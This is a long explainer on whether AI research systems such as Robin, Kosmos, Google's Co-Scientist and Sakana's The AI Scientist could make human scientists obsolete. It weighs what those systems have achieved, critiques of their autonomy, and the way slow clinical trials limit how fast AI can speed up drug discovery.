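# Will AI Systems Make Human Scientists Obsolete?

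## What would it mean for scientists to become obsolete, and who expects it?

Companies, universities and non-profit laboratories are building AI systems meant to do scientific research. An *AI scientist* is a system that takes a general research direction and returns hypotheses, analyses and findings with little human help. A *co-scientist* does parts of a project but leaves at least one main stage to people. Developers now mostly build such systems from *agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as search and code. Some forecasters think this work will leave human researchers with nothing useful to do, but many working scientists think that forecast badly misjudges what research involves.

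The most sweeping prediction comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at practically every intellectual task. *The Science of 2050* (Adam, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, quotes an e-mail in which Bostrom sees "a good likelihood" that such AI will do all scientific research by 2050. He added that some people might keep doing science as a hobby, but "they wouldn't be making any useful contributions."

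A biochemist replied the same month, in Sandwalk's *These AI predictions are becoming ridiculous!* (2026), that if Bostrom were right, nobody would take a PhD in physics or biology after 2050, and that it would be remarkable to see AI collecting fossils in Greenland. The end of the PhD would be an unwelcome consequence of the forecast, but that isn't evidence against it. The fossils are a better objection, because collecting them takes physical work in the field. A commenter under the post defended Bostrom with the fair point that if AI replaces scientists by 2050, it will probably have replaced everyone else too. The forecast depends on superintelligence arriving, and anyone who doubts that has little reason to accept the part about scientists.

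*Nature*'s own editors took a different view in a May 2026 editorial, "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". It accompanied papers on two AI co-scientists: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia's press release, *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop. That is a strong claim, given that the two systems ran on Gemini 2.0, o4-mini and Claude 3.7, which their makers had already superseded when the papers came out. The editorial is about what AI cannot do in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a forecast about 2050.

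### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People also talk past each other because the word covers three different outcomes:

- *Automation of tasks*: a machine can do every stage of research.
- *Loss of human contribution*: adding a person to the machine no longer improves the result.
- *Loss of employment*: nobody pays people to do research.

Bostrom's remark explicitly covers the first two and, by mentioning hobbies, implies the third. The three need not arrive together, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue University in which they clearly did not. The two researchers gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within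 weeks the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments, so far untested, in a sixth.

The agents did most of the tasks involved in routine theoretical research, but people were still needed to decide which results were correct, new and worth having. The two researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the output was still unchecked, so the experiment is better evidence of how much agents can produce than of how good their work is. The researchers also accept that review by agents may one day be as reliable as review by experts, which would remove the contribution they were still making.

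Whether scientists would keep their jobs is a separate question. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask why an institution would pay a researcher rather than buy computing time, but they leave the question open. A university could dismiss researchers who still improve the results, because the same money would produce more results if spent elsewhere. It could also keep paying researchers who no longer improve them, because it needs teachers or wants a person to take responsibility for what it publishes.

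### What machines took over, and what people built first

A typical project has seven stages. Someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, runs the physical experiment, analyses the data, writes up the work, and decides what the result is worth and what to do next. Theoretical work has no physical experiment, which is a large part of why the Purdue agents could get so far on their own.

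People have been trying to automate these stages for about sixty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. Chemists and programmers first had to write expert chemical knowledge into it as explicit rules. BACON, which Herbert Simon and colleagues described in the 1980s, found equations to fit numerical data and rediscovered the form of known scientific laws, but people supplied the data and the rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios that stay constant. In 2009 Ross King's robot scientist Adam carried out the whole cycle. It represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King recalled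 in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) that his team had to encode the background biology and build a large automated laboratory beforehand, and then confirmed the findings by hand. The language-model agents of the 2020s take their background knowledge from text, and people supply the model, the tools and usually a division of labour among specialised components.

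Researchers now need to do much less problem-specific preparation for these systems. DENDRAL's rules were no use for yeast, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira could apply the same kind of agent to thermodynamics or catalysis by describing the field. But the agents still rely on a vast amount of human knowledge. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science argues that AI models can learn only from human scientists, and that AI may never be able to automate science. Adam is hard to reconcile with that argument, because its tests revealed facts about yeast metabolism that no human scientist had known.

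Much of what a researcher knows is *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody has written down, such as knowing why a procedure keeps failing. A model trained on published papers will have had little exposure to it. Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, said in Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* that a human-level AI scientist would need records of how people actually do science, including recordings of how they talk about it, and that almost none exist.

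### The AI scientist and the human quest

Developers use "AI scientist" loosely enough that a chatbot with a literature search could qualify. FutureHouse's other co-founder, Andrew White, has proposed a stricter definition, set out in FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* Under this definition, an AI scientist takes a general direction of discovery as input and produces experimental results, analysis and a paper describing a novel discovery, good enough to pass peer review in a specific domain. FutureHouse says that no system, including its own, has fully met this definition.

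White's definition is part of a four-layer scheme. The top layer is a human with a goal that FutureHouse calls "The Quest", such as figuring out how the human brain works or gaining the ability to deliver any gene to any cell in the body. The second layer is the AI scientist, which continuously updates a model of what is known about the problem and extends it through hypotheses and experiments. It uses a third layer of assistants for particular jobs, such as searching the literature or designing proteins. The bottom layer consists of tools, including laboratory experiments and models like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

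This definition relies on peer review, and reviewers can accept a paper whose claims are false. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute, without knowing that an AI had written them (with varying amounts of human input).

The other is that people hold the top layer only by definition, which doesn't show that a machine couldn't choose a quest. And a quest as broad as "figure out how the human brain works" leaves nearly every real decision to the layer below. Most of what scientists call *research taste*, the judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, goes into much narrower choices. If a machine made all of those choices well, the human layer would still exist, but it wouldn't need many people.

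### What the builders expect

Rodriques has shortened his timetable considerably, though his message has hardly changed. When he and White launched FutureHouse in 2023, they expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously. In November 2025, Rodriques and White wrote in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that their vision of an AI scientist now felt "immediately within reach".

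He says AI multiplies what scientists can do. As a doctoral student, he suspected that even if researchers already had all the information needed to explain the brain, they wouldn't know it, because nobody has time to read everything. That suspicion gave him the idea for FutureHouse, he told MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Hard Fork, he said there was far more science to do than there were scientists. He divided research into deciding what data to gather, gathering it and drawing conclusions, and said that Kosmos, his group's newest AI scientist, was aimed at the last step.

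That is a reasonable description of 2025, but it doesn't establish that scientists will keep their jobs. FutureHouse attributes the multiplying effect to one researcher with an AI scientist being able to do work that used to take a full team. The whole team stays busy if funders want many times more research, but most of its members lose their jobs if funders want the same research for less money. Chirag Shah (2026), in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, notes that some people already ask why anyone should maintain expensive labs full of graduate students and postdocs.

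The claim about multiplying output also has no date attached, so it doesn't settle whether we'll need human scientists in 20 years. That question was among the advertised topics of Gradient Dissent's *He Raised $70M to Cure Every Disease With AI* (2026), a podcast interview with Rodriques. He has said, in Freethink's *Inside the lab training AI to cure diseases*, that he wants to build something "better than we are at understanding complex science". A person can multiply their output with such a machine only as long as they still add something to it.

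King, the most direct of the builders about where this leads, told Robohub that AI will "sooner or later overtake humans in science". He argues that scientific ability, like chess ability, runs along a continuum, with no sharp break between the average person and Newton or Einstein, so faster computers and better algorithms should move machines all the way along it. He works on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Before large language models appeared, he thought the odds of success were falling, but in August 2026 he judged progress to be ahead of schedule.

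King says that AI doesn't yet have the big picture and that a person working with AI beats a person alone. He also expects humans to go on doing science, though without the pipetting. It's hard to see what would guarantee this. He compares today's research group to a cottage industry that factories of science will replace, and says an automated laboratory needn't employ people to move things around. If machines also think better than people, and anyone can copy them by the million, the humans who remain may be there because they want to be, much like Bostrom's hobbyists.

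When the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its system The AI Scientist, it denied that the role of human scientists would diminish. It expected them to "move up the food chain", as quoted by Undark. According to a summary by Machine Learning Street Talk, Robert Lange, a founding researcher at Sakana, says that current systems are good at solving the problems they are given but poor at inventing new ones, and that people will act as "shepherds" to systems that run experiments continuously. His reasoning holds as long as machines remain poor at inventing problems. Asked whether AI will eventually generate research questions and direct research by itself, King said he thought so, but not soon.

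The heads of the largest AI companies talk more about scientific results than about who will produce them. Hard Fork's hosts named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who say AI will let us cure all or most diseases within a decade or two. That could happen whether biologists all keep their jobs or all lose them. Hassabis's colleague Pushmeet Kohli (2026) calls the current generation of AI "a tool in the hands of scientists". By July the company was going further. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that agents may do to research what they have done to coding, and that the difficulty lies in validating the ideas they produce. OpenAI has set target dates for building an automated AI researcher. In *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026), its former head of science, Kevin Weil, describes models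 that are starting to solve problems beyond what people know.

### Lasting roles, and who gains from promising them

Scientists who expect to keep a role in research usually think it will involve making choices and judgments. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) pictures AI continuously reviewing hypotheses against incoming results and keeping the record, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Some reasons for this division of labor would weaken as machines improve. King lists flexibility, tacit experimental understanding and spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable among the things humans still do better, but these all seem like abilities a machine might acquire.

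His list also includes moral responsibility, which differs from the other items because more computing power doesn't make a machine answerable for a drug trial. Schaffner and Torgler build their case on this in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, arguing that output becomes abundant while accountable judgement stays scarce. This is a good argument for keeping some people employed, but a weaker one for thinking that they'll improve the science, because a person can sign for results they no longer understand.

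David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Undark that science is a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, and that a system trained to predict the best answer is something else entirely. He may well be right about the word "science", but patients will take a drug that works, and companies will pay for the research, whether or not the discovery counts as science in his sense.

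Nearly everyone quoted here has something at stake. Rodriques and White run both the non-profit and Edison Scientific, a company that sells their AI scientist. When they announced the company, they reported interest from senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies. Bold claims attract investors and customers, and reassuring scientists helps too, because they are the people who must adopt the product. Rodriques said on Hard Fork that AI executives promise so much partly to generate hype, though he didn't think they were acting in bad faith.

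The same pressure affects how companies describe a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported a dispute over it. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) observes that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers, not as instruments like the microscope. Companies can call a system a "discoverer" to impress investors or a "tool" to avoid worrying people, so neither word is much of a guide to what people will be doing in 2050.

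Academics have an interest too. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Undark that he felt uneasy watching machines generate hypotheses and read the literature, because that is what he does. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. One is FutureHouse's admission that it hasn't yet met its own definition. Another comes from Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who tests AI scientists for hidden errors. He told Undark that people would still have a role however capable the systems became, but added that even this was "not entirely clear".

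## How much of a research project can AI systems do now?

The developers of Robin, Kosmos, Google's Co-Scientist and Sakana's The AI Scientist have published enough detail to show which stages of a project the AI did and which ones people did. Most of their results date from 2025 and came from models that are now outdated, so they give a rough minimum for what AI could do in December 2026.

### Robin and the search for an eye drug

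FutureHouse built Robin from three agents. Crow and Falcon search the literature, and Finch analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test for drugs that might act on it. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them two at a time. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that keeps the retina healthy partly by swallowing its debris. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more debris, reviewed about 400 papers on the subject and ranked 30 existing drugs.

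Researchers tested the top five on cultured cells and uploaded the measurements. Finch found that Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more, and a human analysis gave the same result. Robin then recommended RNA sequencing, which shows which genes a cell is using, to find out what the drug was doing. The researchers ran that experiment too, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In a second round they tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

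The Robin preprint shows that people did more than carry out the physical experiments, although *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) says that was their only role and calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Domain experts compared pairs of hypotheses, and a model turned their verdicts into instructions for Robin's judge. Finch relied heavily on expert-written prompts. Robin specified fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the researchers used fluorescent beads they already had. Because Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, the developers replaced the agent that chose the order with a fixed script.

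Finch's analysis and the human analysis also differ on the main result. In both, ripasudil increased swallowing in a dish, but the increase was 7.5-fold in Finch's analysis and only 1.75-fold in the human one. The human analyst also removed background signal, but there was so little of it that this probably doesn't explain the gap.

Critics mostly attacked the originality of the idea. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease, and that people would have struggled to reach the idea without the agents. Both may be right, since the idea was close to published work but apparently nobody had proposed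 it. Robin's own literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, a drug in the same class as ripasudil, helps sluggish pigment cells from human donors swallow material.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026, with added tests in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Getting cells to swallow more beads is still far from saving anyone's sight, and Nature Asia notes that any treatment would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

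### Kosmos and the six months of work

Robin's successor, Kosmos, does no physical experiments. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it analyses the data and reads the literature for up to 12 hours. Earlier agents lost track of what they were doing on long jobs because a language model can only take in so much text at once. To address this, Kosmos uses a "world model", a structured record that all its agents share (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, it runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the results to the record, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final reports links to the code or paper it is based on.

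Three of Kosmos's seven reported findings repeat work by people. From measurements of mouse brains, Kosmos concluded that cooling mainly affects how cells recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. From solar-cell data, it identified humidity during heating as the most important factor. From maps of neurons in five species, it found that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The original paper on neuron connections was online before the models' training data ended, so the team repeated the run with older models and got the same main results.

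Edison Scientific counts the other four as new, though they vary in novelty. One is statistical evidence that a protein called SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart. A human team had run the same kind of analysis on the same data, and the two resulting lists of 32 proteins had 31 in common. Another is a proposed explanation of how a known genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes. A third is a method for estimating when the material around neurons begins to decline in Alzheimer's disease. For that one, people rewrote the titles and summaries of the findings before Kosmos produced its final report.

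Only the fourth was new to the people who had collected and analysed the data. Kosmos was comparing neurons that are vulnerable early in Alzheimer's with more resistant ones. It found that a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane, became less active with age in the vulnerable cells. It checked whether other flippases compensated, found that nine had declined too, and proposed that the exposed fats act as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. The same pattern appeared in a second mouse dataset and in human data. This is a real chain of reasoning, and it includes a hypothesis that Kosmos tested and dropped, but the evidence is limited to gene activity. Nobody had yet shown that the immune cells eat the neurons for this reason.

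To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. Overall, 79.4% held up:

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

The last figure is rough, since it represents 11 of only 19 statements. But interpretation is the stage where a finding becomes a discovery, and Kosmos tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. A separate evaluation in radiation biology, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three Kosmos hypotheses, and one held up.

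Edison advertised that Kosmos can do in a day what would take its users six months. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that they asked seven scientists how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions, and the answers averaged 6.14 months. These were guesses about work the scientists mostly hadn't done. Rodriques and Hinks admit that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks. First, the three findings that people had already made took about four months each, although nobody recorded how much of that time went into the finding itself. Second, at 15 minutes per paper, 1,500 papers take 375 hours, and at two hours per analysis, 166 analyses take 332 hours, for a total of about 4.1 months of full-time work.

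The estimates are based on how much work Kosmos did, not on how long a person would need to reach the same conclusions. A specialist who already knew the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to reach one of them. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often pursues unproductive leads, and the time it spends on them counts towards the total. The estimates also leave out the work people do before and after the run. They had to collect the data, and Kosmos did best when they had cleaned and labelled it too. Afterwards they have to assess three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, and at the measured error rate about 15 to 20 of the claims in total will be wrong. Kosmos probably does save months of analysis on a suitable dataset, though analysis is only part of a scientist's job. At a launch price of $200 a run, it could be worth using even if most runs produce nothing useful.

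### Co-Scientist and its tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist works on an earlier stage, the hypothesis. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on the same model, Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a referee would, breaking it into assumptions and checking them separately. The Ranking agent runs a tournament between the hypotheses and gives them Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the top-rated hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament. A Meta-review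 agent looks for recurring faults and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions, so the system can improve during a run without retraining.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's answers received higher ratings as it used more computing time, but the system awarded those ratings itself. In a much smaller outside check, experts ranked its answers to 11 problems against those of three ordinary models. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than 2.5, the average for all four systems.

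The laboratory tests are more informative. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Some of these drugs already had supporting evidence, so the team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on a non-leukaemia control line took 180 nanomolar. That 18-fold gap is promising, because a drug has to harm the cancer at doses that spare other cells. But a second leukaemia line was only slightly more sensitive than the control. The other two were much less sensitive, at 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 looks like a lead for one subtype at most.

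In the liver fibrosis test, Gary Peltz of Stanford compared three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist had suggested with two drugs that he had picked himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. According to Google DeepMind (2026), both of his failed, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis in live human liver cells. The best, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz does, but the result suggests that it was useful to look beyond the drugs already prominent in the field. Peltz's team still concluded, in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, that such tools should augment human reasoning and not replace it.

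The third case attracted the most argument. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA that travel between cells in virus-like shells. This DNA carries instructions for the shell's head but not for the tail needed to enter a cell, yet it turns up in many species. After years of experiments, the team found that it picks up tails from different viruses, including tails released by other cells. A new hypothesis can take decades to check, so in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) tested Co-Scientist on this question, whose answer they knew but hadn't published. Within two days it had ranked the right answer first.

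Co-Scientist had a good deal of help, because it had access to the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal tails. At that time the researchers believed that the elements could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reasoned its way past that assumption, or it may simply have overlooked it. Penadés concluded that everything the system needed had already been published in separate pieces, which it then put together. He was still impressed. *ay ay ay ai*, a microbiology newsletter post, quotes him saying that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis is the better test of originality, because nobody knew beforehand whether it was true.

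In all three cases people also chose the problem, and in the drug projects they chose which of the system's suggestions to test in experiments. The number of successes therefore depends on the experts' choices as well as the system's ideas.

### The AI Scientist and papers written by machines

Sakana's The AI Scientist covers more stages of research than the others because it works on machine learning, where an experiment is a program. It can test an idea about training neural networks by writing and running code, then write up the result, without anyone doing lab work. *The more you automate, the less you see* credits the second version of The AI Scientist with generating hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers, but credits Robin only with generating hypotheses.

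In 2025 Sakana's staff picked three AI-generated papers from a larger batch and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, whereas the main conference rejects most of them. Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

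Like Carl's papers, Sakana's entry shows that machines can get work accepted at the easier venues. It's less clear that the papers are worth reading, since reviewers have only a few hours and rarely rerun the code. ICLR's 2026 rules required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything they submitted. Those rules make someone accountable for false claims, but they don't help reviewers find them.

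### The case against autonomous AI scientists

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that none of this adds up to autonomy and that bigger models won't supply it. They restrict the claim to the natural sciences. In mathematics, software can check a proof in seconds, and they don't dispute that machines can work alone there. Elsewhere they see four obstacles:

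- People still pick the problems, and AI tempts them towards whatever is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while AI adoption narrows the range of topics studied by 4.63%.
- Models learn from published papers, which leave out tacit knowledge and most failures.
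- Developers train models to give answers that human raters like, which pulls them towards consensus.
- Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, whereas research means changing course as results come in.

For the third obstacle, they ran their own experiment, asking 12 leading models for new hypotheses that would extend each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. They then converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In materials science, answers from different companies' models (0.64) were only slightly more varied than repeated answers from one model (0.72). Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses from 2.9 to only 3.6. This is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation. It doesn't show that people would do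 better, because the experiment compared only models, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also have similar ideas. The experiment also doesn't show that training on human preferences caused the convergence.

On the fourth obstacle, Bisht and colleagues cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who examined more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The best reply to Bisht and colleagues comes from the same study, which found that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. They take this to mean that better software won't fix the agents, but it also suggests that better models might, and models have been improving quickly.

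Some of the objections already look weaker. Bisht and colleagues write that current agents have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the models behind their predictions. Robin did at least part of this when it used the first round of drug tests to choose the second, and Kosmos dropped its idea about compensating flippases when the data contradicted it. Humans no longer choose every problem either, since the Purdue agents found their own questions within a broad area. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), published in November, describes a system that can select its own hypotheses in one mode, though its main workflow is designed for scientists to make that choice. Choosing which hypothesis to test is also a much narrower decision than choosing what a field needs.

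There is also evidence that people still improve the work. Bisht and colleagues report a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI working together produced the best research, and quality fell under full automation. This suggests that the systems in the study don't make human scientists obsolete in the second sense, but it is only weak evidence about later systems.

A better model can't easily make up for what its training data leaves out, but different data might supply it. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses, and it beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions that would work. They could do this only because someone had kept those records. When Robin's researchers swapped cell fragments for beads, they relied on knowledge of their own laboratory that Robin could not look up.

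## Do slow experiments limit what faster thinking can achieve?

Robin could choose its second round of drugs only after people had grown the cells, added the first round and measured the effects. If thinking gets much faster and experiments don't, experiments become the *bottleneck*, the slowest stage, which limits the pace of the whole process. Much of the disagreement about how soon AI will transform science is about how much experiments will slow it down.

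### The compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained in biology, made the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He counts those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory work through a computer.

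His argument is mainly about tools. He thinks most progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, and that more talent could produce these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, a large AI workforce could pursue hundreds at once. The argument is reasonable, but his examples are all ideas that worked. In 1990, a researcher would have had to pick CRISPR out from all the other bacterial oddities that turned out to be useless, and some of that sorting takes experiments.

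Amodei concedes that cells and animals grow at their own pace, many experiments must be done in sequence, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws slow progress. He is therefore very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year. But he blames most of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because it takes a huge trial to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is achievable for drugs that work very well.

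Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse told the Hard Fork podcast in December 2025 that the idea of curing most diseases within a decade was "crazy", because trials take years. He thought 30 years was plausible. Rodriques sells an AI scientist to drug companies, so he had little commercial reason to play down what it could do.

Amodei has since talked more about regulators. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast", and that new drugs would overwhelm the approval process. He guessed that powerful AI was one to three years away, which would put the end of the compressed century between 2032 and 2039. In June, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. He asked agencies to set standards now for accepting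 simulations in place of some animal tests, and synthetic comparison groups in place of some trial participants.

### What the bottleneck costs

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies equally well to research:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In a hypothetical 12-year drug project, discovery takes 4 years and trials take 8. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't shorten the trials, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 8.4 years, which is 1.43 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would save less than five more months, because the trials would still take 8 years.

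The formula also shows what Amodei's forecast requires. To make the whole project ten times faster, the part that AI can't shorten must take no more than a tenth of the original 12 years, or about 14 months. That is close to his figure of one year per drug. So a compressed century requires more than faster discovery. Either trials must shrink to about a year, or the extra progress must come from running many more projects at once. Rodriques's 30 years fits this arithmetic fairly well, since a decade leaves room for one 8.4-year project and 30 years leaves room for three in a row, each building on the last.

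The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They model an economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Automation makes some tasks cheap and plentiful, and growth then depends on the ones that stay slow. Similarly, trials in the invented project go from 67% to 95% of the total time.

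Slow experiments limit how fast science moves, but that doesn't mean human scientists will still do the thinking. If untested ideas are already waiting for trials, another person with ideas adds very little. The contributions of trial nurses, technicians and patients willing to take part become more valuable instead.

### Better drugs and shorter trials

Supporters of Amodei's forecast can argue that AI could reduce failures in drug trials, which is a stronger reply than faster discovery. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to 20%, 100 candidates would lead to 20 approvals instead of 10, even if each trial took as long as before. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it measures only how long a project takes. Fewer failures would also shorten the wait for patients with an untreatable disease, because companies often learn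 that an approach is wrong only when it fails in people.

Amodei relies more on the size of a drug's effect, and the statistics partly support him. Suppose a trial compares fractures in two equal groups, one taking a bone drug and one not. By a standard formula, the trial needs about 250 fractures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the risk by 30%, but only about 65 for a drug that halves it. With the same number of patients, the second trial would take less than a third as long.

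Safety testing is harder to speed up. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, however well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, researchers need five years to find it, unless they can measure an earlier sign of it.

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that people confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. She says Amodei forecast in the Patel interview that trials will take one year. Patel, not Amodei, supposed this, but Amodei's essay uses nearly the same figure, so her criticism still applies.

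Her best example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drug effects in these rats predict effects in people so well that 83.7% of the large final trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent and depend partly on who happens to fall, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Drug companies already had the good predictions that AI is supposed to provide, and they mostly invested elsewhere. Amodei could answer that a much stronger drug would need a smaller trial, and the calculations above support this, but predicting better which drugs work would not by itself produce stronger ones.

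Regulators could remove some of the delay by accepting *surrogate endpoints*, early biological signs that reliably predict a benefit to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration usually accepts such signs for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. But getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo says the science didn't cause the delay. AI could help to find new surrogates, but somebody would still have to persuade the regulator to accept them.

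The 8 years of trials in the invented project are therefore not all spent on biology. If 3 of them went on recruitment and paperwork, and reform and AI together made that work ten times faster too, the project would take 5.7 years. That is much less than 12 years, but still far more than 14 months.

### AI-discovered drugs so far

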